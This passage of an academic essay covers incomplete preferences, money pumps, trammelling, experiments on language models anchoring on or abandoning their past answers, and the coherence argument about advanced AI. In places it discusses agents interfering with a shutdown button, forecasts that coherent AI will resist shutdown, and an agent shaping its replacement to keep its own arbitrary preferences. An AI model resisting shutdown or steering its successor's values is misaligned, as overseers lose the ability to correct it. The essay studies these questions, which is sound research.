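Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if its way of choosing never permits it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The buyer without memory is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because it may end up with A− but doesn't have to.

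The theorems assume that no circle of preferences contains a strict preference, a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. The professor's preferences violate it. Bradley showed that an agent following Strong Maximality always has an option it may choose if and only if its preferences meet this condition. Petersen proves that such an agent cannot be exploited, even if it never looks ahead, as long as chance plays no part.

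Opportunism requires the third step of the rule. When the agent knows the whole tree, the proof starts from the fact that a plan nothing beats at the start will also be unbeaten later, when fewer plans are available. So an agent that sets out on an acceptable plan always has at least one originally acceptable plan left, and step 3 removes any plan that wasn't acceptable at the start. Repeating the argument at each choice shows that the agent must finish with a result that nothing available at the start could beat.

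When chance is involved, Petersen also assumes that the agent values a plan by averaging over what might happen, weighted by probability, that its preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree, and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The last assumption is unnecessary if the agent predicts its later choices by working backwards, using Dynamic Strong Maximality at each point. A resolute agent doesn't need Dynamic Strong Maximality, because it carries out whatever acceptable plan it picked at the outset.

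The theorems assume that an agent values plans by such an average, so they apply to agents with gaps in their preferences but not to agents that violate independence. McClennen's agent falls outside them because it preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble but reversed its ranking when both became unlikely.

The rule also can't protect an agent that lacks relevant information. If the buyer doesn't know that Northgate gives discounts to Southgate's customers, it may keep A and regret it later. But an agent with complete preferences that ranked A and B equally could make the same mistake, so the cause is the missing information, not the gap in the buyer's preferences.

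### Whether agents gain by filling the gaps

Wentworth once argued that a financial market can avoid exploitation without maximising any single utility function. In his view, its preferences are incomplete because the trades it will make depend on the path it has taken. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell reverse this position and argue that a system with incomplete preferences can do better, by its own standards, if it completes them.

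Their example is a shared pizza. The two swap toppings only when both prefer the new one, with these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swapping from anchovy to pepperoni. They would do better if each gave up his veto in the right proportion.

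Suppose David and John get one offer an evening. On 40 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 20 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. David agrees always to allow the swap to pepperoni, and they toss a coin once to decide whether John must always allow the swap to anchovy. On average, they swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 20. They eat anchovy as often as before, on average, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

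The argument also applies to any single agent that prefers one option to another but can rank neither against a third, like the buyer with A, A− and B. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to commit itself to a more complete ranking. They argue that an agent with no such improvement left to make acts as if it had a single utility function.

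Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several problems with the argument. John and David ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract. They also have to agree on how likely each offer is, and the contract may need to change as they learn more. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the foresight could come from a designer, evolution or training, which shapes a short-sighted agent's preferences beforehand.

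Thornley replies that the gain comes from abandoning the veto rule and doesn't require complete preferences. If the pair know that anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, the Caprice Rule already forbids them to stay with mushroom. If they don't know, they may miss the pepperoni, but they won't notice anything that would lead them to change their preferences.

Wentworth answers that an agent may think about the future and still not know which trades will come, and that small decision trees leave out this uncertainty. Thornley extends the rule to such cases by treating a swap as a lottery. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that Northgate will offer A+ after the buyer moves to Southgate, and an 80% chance that the buyer would accept the offer. Moving then gives a 40% chance of A+ and a 60% chance of B, and the buyer can compare this lottery with A in the usual way. If the buyer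 can't rank the two, neither choice is dominated.

Thornley also points out that completing an agent's preferences doesn't always help a short-sighted one. Suppose such an agent chooses between A and B. Sometimes choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, and sometimes choosing A would have led to an offer of B+, a better version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p and the two cases are equally likely, it misses a sure gain with probability

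0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first case has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, always choosing B lowers the figure to 0.4. Only foresight can lower it to zero, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule and keep its gaps.

Thornley seems right that an agent can avoid dominated plans without complete preferences. But he concedes that the agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. If someone offered to make the buyer prefer Northgate to Southgate, the change wouldn't lead it to choose the one it now likes less, since it now prefers neither. A designer or a training process might therefore fill the gap without the agent resisting.

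### Trammelling

Past choices might also fill the gaps gradually. Each time the history rule applies, it excludes an option that the agent's preferences left open. After enough choices, the agent might behave as if it had a complete ranking, which would depend on the order in which offers arrived. Petersen calls this trammelling. It matters to Thornley because he hopes to build agents with preferential gaps between being shut down at different times, so that they don't try to cause or prevent a shutdown.

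Petersen's answer for a known tree relies on the distinction between what an agent may, must and does choose. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but its preferences haven't changed and it could still have gone for the water. Similarly, the buyer's refusal of A− after giving up A follows from a set of acceptable plans that was fixed at the start.

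Unforeseen offers are harder to handle. Suppose the buyer thinks it has a single choice between A and B, and picks B. Northgate then unexpectedly offers A−. If the buyer now applies the rule to every option it has had since the start, it must keep B, although it ranks B neither above nor below A−. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling. He proves that trammelling can't happen if the growing decision tree contains only outcomes that were already available.

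He proves that trammelling has a limit. If an agent's options fall into classes, and it can rank any two options within a class but none across classes, then the best option in each class always remains open. Suppose the buyer ranks each supplier's contracts by price but can never rank a Northgate contract against a Southgate one. History may exclude the more expensive contracts from each supplier, but it can't make the buyer favour one supplier's cheapest contract over the other's.

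Many real preferences don't divide this neatly. A buyer that can't rank Northgate at $40 against Southgate at $40 would presumably prefer either one to Northgate at $4,000. Because it can rank the $4,000 contract against each of the others, all three would have to be in one class, yet it can't rank the two $40 contracts against each other. The pizza example has the same problem, because its full menu includes sausage, which both eaters rank above everything else. Petersen has a weaker result that doesn't need separate classes. If the agent can't rank any of the available options against one another and prefers no other option to any of them, history can't settle the choice between them.

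Wentworth's main objection is that Petersen's answer moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks one plan arbitrarily and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If that plan involves interfering with the agent's shutdown button, he argues, the fact that another plan was also permissible doesn't help someone who wants the agent to leave the button alone.

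Petersen replies that complete preferences would predict the wrong choices elsewhere. Consider an agent that never takes A when A+ is available but might take either A+ or B. If we describe it as indifferent between A+ and B, we have to predict that it would always take B+ over A+, since B+ is better than B. But an agent with a gap might still take A+.

Petersen and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. Petersen shows that a gap in an agent's preferences can survive in how it would choose from other menus, which is enough to show that the rule hasn't completed those preferences. Wentworth asks what the agent will do once it is following a plan, and a surviving gap doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what its designers want. Petersen agrees that permissibility isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and notes that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements.

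### What history can't justify

Under each of these rules, the agent uses its past choices to exclude an option that would lose something. None of the rules gives it a reason to favour its earlier pick over an option it now strictly prefers. If the buyer moves to Southgate at $40 and can later get the same contract for $38, it should switch to the $38 contract. An agent that valued its existing contract at $5 extra because it had already chosen it would refuse, and nothing in Mandler, Thornley or Petersen supports that refusal.

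The rules also depend on what counts as a result. The pump with A− compares only the contracts the agent ends up with. But if the buyer spends six months with Southgate, which treats its workers better, before returning to Northgate at $45, it may be unable to rank that whole sequence against staying with Northgate at $40 throughout. In that case its plan isn't dominated, and a rule based only on the final contract would block a harmless trade. Old choices therefore constrain an agent less clearly than recent ones, at least when it cares about what happens in between.

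An agent can follow such a rule only if its log records the offer it turned down, Northgate at $40, as well as its purchase from Southgate. The bonus rule requires only the name of the last supplier. An experimenter could therefore delete the rejected offer from the log and leave the purchase in place. If the agent sticks to Southgate just as firmly, it probably isn't doing so to avoid a loss.

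## Whether language models keep to choices for reasons

On the account drawn from McClennen, Bratman and Holton, a committed agent adopts its own plan after some assessment and gives it up when the facts behind it change. Several experiments on language models bear on whether a model had a plan, whether the choice was its own, and how it responds to new information. None was designed to test commitment in this sense, so their results need to be interpreted with some care.

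### When a model can see its own answer

In the experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, researchers first asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They recorded its answer and its confidence, then used a second prompt to ask for a final answer. Some of the second prompts showed the first answer, while others replaced it with "xx", so the model had no record of its choice. Researchers couldn't do this with people, because people remember their answers.

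The second prompt also included advice from another language model. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The prompt also stated how often the adviser was right, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, its answers and its accuracy. Two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy gave 36 versions of each question.

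Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in every version. Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 500, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 150. The OpenAI models got harder questions so that all four models would be right about 75% to 82% of the time. Confidence here means the probability a model gave to an answer, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. The researchers tracked confidence in the option the model had picked first, even if it later switched.

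Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion, the model never changed it. When the answer was hidden and the adviser gave no opinion, the averages imply that the model changed about one answer in eight, because of chance and small differences in the prompt.

Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21. New evidence can't explain this, because the first answer was just as likely to be right whether or not the model could see it. The model's confidence was about right when the answer was hidden and it received no advice.

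Two further experiments make simple explanations less likely. In one, Gemma 3 12B had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, against 8.8% when the record showed its real answer, so it wasn't just copying. In the other, the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities. The model still changed fewer answers when it could see its earlier answers (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%). The need to recall facts from training therefore isn't the only reason the model relies on text in the prompt.

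### Whose answer it was

When the prompt credited the visible answer to a different model of similar size, Gemma 3 12B changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the model has an irrational tendency to stick with its own answers.

But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. An agent that knew nothing about authorship and cared only about reliability might also ignore an answer from such a source. To separate the two explanations, the prompt would have to say that the other model was correct about 75% of the time, like Gemma.

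The label was also false, since Gemma had produced the answer, yet one sentence in the prompt was enough to remove the answer's influence on the model. So even if authorship affects what the model does, it does so through what the record says about who wrote the answer. The authorship condition for commitment requires more than a record of authorship, and an agent that relies on the record can meet it only when the record is accurate or when something else reveals a forgery.

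### How much contrary advice should count

Advice gives the model a reason to change its mind, and here there is a standard for how much it should. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and r the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r].

Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should drop to 63%, so it should still keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's initial confidence, and an adviser who is right half the time shouldn't change that confidence.

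Gemma 3 12B switched answers far more readily. The researchers ran 10,000 questions per condition with the first answer hidden and found the confidence level below which the model switched more than half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma 3 12B mostly switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The adviser in the first row was no more accurate than a coin flip, yet when it disagreed, the model usually changed its answer unless its confidence was at least 77%. Just below the thresholds in the table, the model nearly always changed its answer, while just above them it mostly kept it.

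The other models show a similar excess. The last two columns of the next table cover the cases where the first answer was hidden, and give the actual change in confidence divided by the change Bayes' rule requires. A ratio of 1 would be ideal.

| Model | Answers changed after disagreement, hidden → visible | Confidence gained from seeing the answer | Disagreement, actual ÷ ideal | Agreement, actual ÷ ideal |
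|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% → 39.2% | 0.21 | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% → 39.2% | 0.20 | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% → 83.8% | 0.14 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% → 36.2% | not measured | not measured | not measured |

OpenAI didn't give access to the numbers needed to measure o1-preview's confidence. A fifth model, DeepSeek's with 7 billion parameters, couldn't use the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after disagreement (33.7%), so the researchers didn't analyse it further.

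The models shifted by roughly the right amount in response to agreement, but two to three times too far in response to disagreement. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential, though they note that deference alone should make models overreact to agreement too. Perhaps models have also learned that people seldom mention a conflicting answer unless the first one was wrong.

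### Why this is neither stubbornness nor commitment

These models gave contrary advice too much weight, even when they could see their own answers, whereas a stubborn agent would give it too little. After the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing its own answer, Gemma 3 12B still reacted to disagreement twice as strongly as it should have under Bayes' rule.

The two errors can hide each other. The next table gives each model's average confidence in its first answer minus the Bayesian value, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

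| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, answer hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| No advice, answer visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agreement, answer hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agreement, answer visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Disagreement, answer hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagreement, answer visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

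When Gemma 3 27B is shown its own answer along with disagreement, it gains too much confidence from one source and too little from another. These errors roughly cancel, so its score of 0.007 is close to that of a perfectly rational model. Testing only this condition would wrongly suggest that the model weighs its past answer and new evidence correctly.

GPT-4o shows most clearly why the pattern isn't commitment. When it received no advice, seeing its first answer cut the rate at which it changed that answer from 35.2% to 0.7%. When the advice disagreed with its answer, the rate fell only from 87.9% to 83.8%. The researchers think GPT-4o may have been so sensitive to disagreement that seeing the answer could make little difference. A committed agent's plan should hold best against weak objections and passing temptations, but GPT-4o kept its visible first answer reliably only when nothing challenged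 it.

The models changed their answers more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when they had been more confident, as they should. A regression fitted to Gemma 3 12B's answers on four-option factual questions also predicted its behaviour on maths problems, so the pattern isn't limited to questions about latitude. The regression used only the model's initial confidence, the advice and whether the answer was visible.

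A belief about a fact such as a latitude should also simply follow the evidence. No one books a flight or arranges a warehouse based on the model's first answer, so keeping that answer has none of the benefits that could justify commitment. The experiment shows that the models are pulled towards their past answers even without those benefits, but it can't show whether a model would handle a real plan better. GPT-4o and o1-preview also date from 2024, and newer models may weigh advice differently.

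### Money for a failing division

An investment is closer to the kind of choice an agent might commit to. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials on a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to look for escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project because one has already invested in it.

Their first experiment, with 2,000 trials, copies a classic study by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. In that study, people gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model plays a finance executive who puts $10 million of research money into one of two divisions. Five years later it learns how the division has done and splits another $20 million between them. In half the trials, a predecessor made the first investment instead. The table shows the average amount the originally funded division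 received.

| Results since the first investment | The model had funded it | A predecessor had funded it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

How much money the model gave a division depended heavily on the division's results and hardly at all on whether the model or a predecessor had chosen it. After bad results, the model gave about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen itself than to one a predecessor had chosen, which is the reverse of what people do. After good results, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

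In the toy rule, this could be a small negative bonus for a past choice that went badly. But two other differences could each account for the half a million dollars. A model that had made the first investment was told that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on good judgement. It had also picked its division after reading the company's accounts, while the predecessor's division was chosen at random.

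The model seems to meet the condition about new facts here, since it moved most of the money away from a division that had done badly. It is less clear how much it should have moved. The scenario doesn't specify how well five bad years predict the next five, so there is no equivalent of Bayes' rule for calculating the right amount.

In a second experiment, also with 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. The model never endorsed a plan to reinvest in a failing division. But it endorsed moving the money elsewhere in only 12.6% of cases after bad results, compared with 85.8% after good ones, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment. Barkett and colleagues report a 26% overall rate of support for escalation, but that figure also counts endorsements of both plans. This experiment couldn't detect self-anchoring because the model was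 judging somebody else's decision.

### Two executives in discussion

Escalation appeared when two copies of the model discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) when they decided jointly as peers, compared with 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one decided and the other only advised.

This large difference suggests that having a second agent check the first won't necessarily correct a bad investment. It is weaker evidence about anchoring, because every trial used bad results and a high level of responsibility, so there was no version with a different first choice or a different author for comparison. Perhaps peers agree by building on whatever one of them proposes first.

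The reported allocations are also inconsistent. The average share for the consumer division is 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, the same figures as the escalation rates. The groups are nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%, but the reported figure is 48.7%. The escalation counts may still be right, but someone should check them against the raw data before relying on them.

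### A role that comes with a motive

In the last experiment, the model gave a failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget across 2,000 trials, and at least 60% in 97.45% of them. The prompt cast the model as a vice-president who had championed this division for over twenty years while a rival division gained ground. The character was going through a divorce, feared for his job and reputation, had a child's college fees to pay, and held stock options tied to the failing division.

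The model had made no earlier choice of its own, so it could anchor only on the character's past, which the prompt supplied. The options also give the character a reason unrelated to the past for favouring the division, because he gains if it recovers. A sensible person in his position might do what the model did, at the company's expense. The prompt also includes an instruction to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and thinking about his legacy, which comes close to describing the behaviour under test.

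Role-play therefore seems the better explanation. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is extreme. They compare the result with an even split, but there is no reason to treat an even split as neutral. A better comparison would keep the character, the divorce and the options and change only which division he had championed. If the model still gave more money to the division his options favoured, it would be acting on the character's interests. If it moved the money to the division he had now championed, his past would matter in itself, although it would still be the character's past and not the model's.

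The number of trials also makes the result look firmer than it is. The first quartile and the median of the allocations are both 64.61%, and the third quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%. So at least a quarter of the trials gave the first figure and about a quarter gave the second. The model was mostly repeating a few answers to one prompt, and a slightly different prompt might have produced others.

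The result still matters for people who deploy agents, because developers routinely give models a role with a history and a stake in some outcome. A model that plays such a role well may keep investing in a failing project even if it has no tendency to favour its own choices. In that case, changing the role would help more than training the model to anchor less.

### Whether a change of mind follows a change of belief

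If a model responds to reasons, its intended action should mostly change when its view of the situation does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model moves through a nine-by-nine grid, where it must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, reasons in writing, and moves one square.

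The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move immediately. Across 1,276 decisions, the probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. When the reasoning contained an explicit conclusion, the preference had almost always settled before that conclusion appeared, by a median of 523 tokens.

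For 46 of these decisions, they also asked the model at each sentence whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers were correct before and after.

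The model may have reasons for changing its mind that the six questions don't capture. The whole grid is visible from the start, so the task is mostly to find a route. Someone who notices that a corridor leads nowhere will turn round without changing any belief about the four squares beside them. The questions don't ask about routes, and the model answered them in separate runs, so its answers may reflect information that it didn't use when choosing. Adding the answers to a statistical model did improve its predictions of when the preferred move would get worse.

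Another measure compares the chosen move with the best one available given what the model seems to believe. The researchers estimated those beliefs from the model's internal states and its values from the moves it made. The belief–action gap is then

R = max over a of E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen move)],

where V(a) is the value of the position that move a leads to and E averages over the places where the model might think it is. In their worked example, going up is worth 3.95 and the model goes right, which is worth 2.47, so the gap is 1.48.

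Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning to 0.268 after it reasoned. Its estimated beliefs about where it was became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of its position doesn't explain the improvement. The value estimates are rough, though. On positions kept out of the fitting, they predicted only 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

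The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers paired the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the mismatched reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed its move in just 5.8% of cases.

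A single sentence could have nearly as much effect. It was written in the model's own voice, and it said that the model should double-check and that the correct move was its second favourite. Okcu and colleagues report that this switched the choice in every case where the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice 9.6% of the time. The double-checking sentence contained no fact about the grid, so the switching looks like the overreaction to disagreement in the latitude experiment, except that here the objection appears to come from the model itself. Both tests forced an immediate answer, and a model that could keep reasoning might recover.

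### Where a plan would have to be

The model has no plan for its later choice in any of these experiments. The latitude question has no later stage to plan for. The finance executive decides on $10 million without hearing that another $20 million will follow. The grid-world agent often works out a route in its reasoning, but at the next square it sees neither that reasoning nor its previous moves and has to start again. If it keeps to a route, it does so because a similar grid leads it to similar reasoning, rather than because of its earlier decision.

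So the grid world can show only how an intention forms within one decision. Armstrong's "commitment direction" is even less informative, since it traces the effect of one inserted word.

### Varying the plan, the author and the facts

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time in a choice with consequences. Suppose the office-supplies agent has a fixed budget for the quarter and must have enough left at the end to buy a printer. Two suppliers, Northgate and Southgate, start with equal offers. The agent writes a plan to use one supplier all quarter because this makes the invoices easier to check, and then picks Northgate.

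The experimenter copies the log and edits it to make eight versions, which cover every combination of three changes:

- The log keeps the plan, or it shows only the first order.
- It credits the plan and the order to this agent, or to an equally accurate copy of the model that handled orders last week and has no authority now.
- Before the next order, a notice gives some irrelevant news, or it says that new software merges all suppliers' invoices, which removes the reason for the plan.

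In every version, the agent reads that the first two offers were equal and that using one supplier makes invoices simpler, so neither the first order nor the plan gives it extra information.

Southgate then offers a discount on the next order. The experimenter varies its size from run to run to find the discount at which the agent leaves Northgate half the time. That discount measures how much the agent will give up to stay, and different explanations predict different effects on it.

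| If the agent stays because of | Adding the plan | Crediting the log to this agent | Merging the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of simple invoices alone | No effect | No effect | Removes the whole amount |
| A bonus for whatever was chosen last | No effect | No effect | Leaves the bonus |
| A pull towards its own choices | No effect | Raises the amount | Leaves the pull |
| Commitment to its own plan | Raises the amount | Raises it if there is a plan | Removes the whole amount |

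A real agent may mix these, so the experimenter should estimate the size of each effect. The commitment hypothesis makes the most specific prediction, that the agent will pay extra to stay with a plan in only one of the eight versions, where the plan is its own and the reason for it still holds. Suppose that at some fixed discount this raises the chance of staying from 50% to 73%, the effect of a bonus of 1 under the logit rule. The experimenter would then need roughly 300 runs per version, or 2,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern at the usual level of significance. The runs should use different products, supplier names and wordings, because repeating one prompt adds little information if the model keeps giving the same answer.

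A useful third kind of notice would have Southgate's sales agent say that staying with Northgate is a mistake, without giving any facts. A committed agent should keep its plan after this message but reconsider it after the news about the invoices. The latitude and grid-world results suggest that some models would drop the plan about as readily for the bare claim as for the news.

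## What path dependence does to the argument that advanced AI will be coherent

A model that keeps an answer because it can see that it gave it, or drops one because somebody objected, doesn't look like an agent with a single fixed ranking of outcomes. A well-known argument implies that more advanced systems will lose these habits. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a version of it in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed it in later essays. This coherence argument has three premises:

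1. Advanced AI will avoid exploitation.
2. Only agents that act as if maximising expected utility avoid exploitation.
3. Knowing that an AI acts this way helps us predict what it will do.

The words "as if" mean that the AI need not calculate any utilities. Supporters of the argument have used it to forecast that advanced AI will pursue goals persistently, gather resources and resist shutdown. If the argument is sound, self-anchoring is a temporary fault that developers, or the systems themselves, will remove.

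### What the theorems prove

Writers often support the claim that only expected-utility maximisers avoid exploitation by citing "coherence theorems". The theorems they usually cite don't establish it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent acts as if maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | It has nothing to do with losses |
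| Savage | Much the same, but with probabilities derived from the agent's preferences | It has nothing to do with losses |
| Dutch book | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that leave no possible circumstance out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

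Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, but his derivation leaves out completeness and continuity. *Money-Pump Arguments* partly fills this gap by arguing for each axiom separately. However, its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume complete preferences. And an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pump used to argue for completeness by remembering what it turned down, as Thornley's and Petersen's rules require.

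History-dependent choice therefore defeats the premise. It also lets McClennen's resolute agent violate independence without paying the broker. A simple bonus for the last choice does not, in general, protect an agent in this way.

The argument for continuity fails for a separate reason. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it also prefers A minus a cent to B, it must prefer A minus a cent to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a cent to remove any risk of C, whether 10% or one in a billion. The agent gets something it wants for its cent, so it hasn't accepted a sure loss, though the payment may look excessive.

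A defender can reply that a money-pump theorem does exist if we allow it some assumptions. Let P(i, j) be the most an agent would pay to move from situation i to situation j, with a negative number meaning that it would demand payment. Suppose that no loop of moves has a positive total, so nobody can lead the agent round in a circle at a profit. Then

P(1, 2) > 0 and P(2, 3) > 0 together imply P(3, 1) < 0,

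because otherwise the three prices would add up to more than zero.

The proof is sound, but P depends only on where the agent is and where it might go. An agent that chose Northgate must therefore name the same price for leaving as one that inherited the account, which rules out self-anchoring by assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover a kind of loss that matters here. An agent that gives a bonus of 2 to whichever supplier it has, however it got it, would demand 2 to switch between equal suppliers in either direction. Every loop between them then has a negative total, so the agent passes the test. But it would still lose money by paying a fee of 1 to avoid a free switch to an equal supplier.

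Defenders can also point out that people rarely list every assumption when they describe a theorem in plain English. On a charitable reading, they mean that an agent that already has complete and transitive preferences will follow a dominated policy unless it maximises expected utility. The complete class theorem supports that claim. But this reading greatly narrows the argument, which was supposed to show that advanced AI would have such preferences.

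Even the restricted claim allows some self-anchoring. An agent that picks either of two equal suppliers and stays with it while they remain equal still maximises expected utility, because any choice between equally good options does. So the premise fails in the form Omohundro and Yudkowsky need, and its restricted version rules out only the self-anchoring that overrides a preference.

### How much pressure there is to avoid losses

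There are plausible reasons to expect advanced AI to avoid being exploited. Developers work hard to make systems competent, customers abandon the less competent ones, and AI increasingly helps improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems less exploitable.

But successful organisations often tolerate exploitable preferences. Suppose three directors rank three projects X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, from best to worst. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so a board that decides by majority vote has circular preferences. Company boards in competitive markets vote this way, presumably because few people can exploit the circular preferences and because voting has other benefits.

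People could also exploit a perfect utility maximiser in most of the ways they exploit one another. A fraudster could lie to it, a trader could use information it lacks, and a stronger party could threaten it. Developers might therefore protect a purchasing agent better by teaching it to recognise false invoices than by removing its last weakness to money pumps.

Removing every weakness would also take a lot of computation. Exact expected-utility maximisation over a detailed description of the world takes more than any real system has, so an advanced AI could at best approximate it. More intelligence may not bring it closer. The psychologist Keith Stanovich observed in 2013 that many animals satisfy the axioms of rational choice better than humans do. One explanation is that people respond to more features of a situation, which gives their preferences more ways to conflict. An agent's own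 history is one of these features.

There is still pressure against policies that lose in situations the agent actually meets. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a similarly weak conclusion against Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Grace argues that coherence arguments give a push towards goal-directed behaviour, which means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. That push may exist but be too weak to make an agent fully goal-directed.

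A calculation suggests how weak the push against self-anchoring might be. Suppose that each week the rival supplier's offer is anywhere from $5 worse to $5 better than the current supplier's, with every value equally likely. An agent with a bonus worth s dollars loses money only when the rival is better by less than s. For s up to 5, its average loss per order is

∫₀ˢ (x/10) dx = s²/20.

A $2 bonus costs 20 cents per order, a $1 bonus costs 5 cents, and a 50-cent bonus costs just over a cent. Because the loss is proportional to the square of the bonus, training that rewards savings would strongly discourage a large bonus but barely affect a small one. If every training task contained only one purchase, training wouldn't discourage a bonus of either size, because the agent would never have an earlier purchase to repeat.

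The pressure to avoid exploitation also doesn't always remove the effects of history. Suppose the agent values A at 10 and B at 11.5, but adds a bonus of 2 to whichever it already has. It has A, and it now helps to train its replacement. If it judges the replacement's choices by its own current scores of 12 for A and 11.5 for B, it would want a replacement that keeps A, and could get one by giving it a fixed utility of 12 for A. The replacement would have no bonus and no money pump would work on it, but its values would still preserve an arbitrary first choice. An agent might not judge its replacement this way, but the need to avoid exploitation wouldn't stop it from doing so.

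### What a utility function would let us predict

Even if we knew that an advanced AI would act as if maximising expected utility, we couldn't rule out any behaviour from that alone, because any sequence of choices fits some utility function when outcomes can include the agent's history. To get a prediction, we have to limit the utility functions and beliefs that the AI might have. We could assume, for example, that its utility function is simple and its probabilities follow the evidence. These limits have to come from knowledge of how developers build and train AI, and our predictions may then depend mostly on that knowledge.

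Path dependence adds a difficulty that such limits don't remove. If 100 copies of the office-supplies agent, each with a bonus of 2, face two suppliers that stay exactly equal, about 50 will happen to start with Northgate and 50 with Southgate, and each will then keep its first supplier.

An observer who pools the copies' first orders will conclude that the agent is indifferent and predict that each later order is equally likely to go either way. Watching just one copy lets an observer predict that copy's later orders correctly, but the same predictions will be wrong for about half of the other copies' orders. To predict them all, an observer needs the utilities, the size of the bonus and each copy's first order. The premise about prediction can still hold, but only for an observer who models the history as well as the outcomes.

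### The evidence that larger models are more coherent

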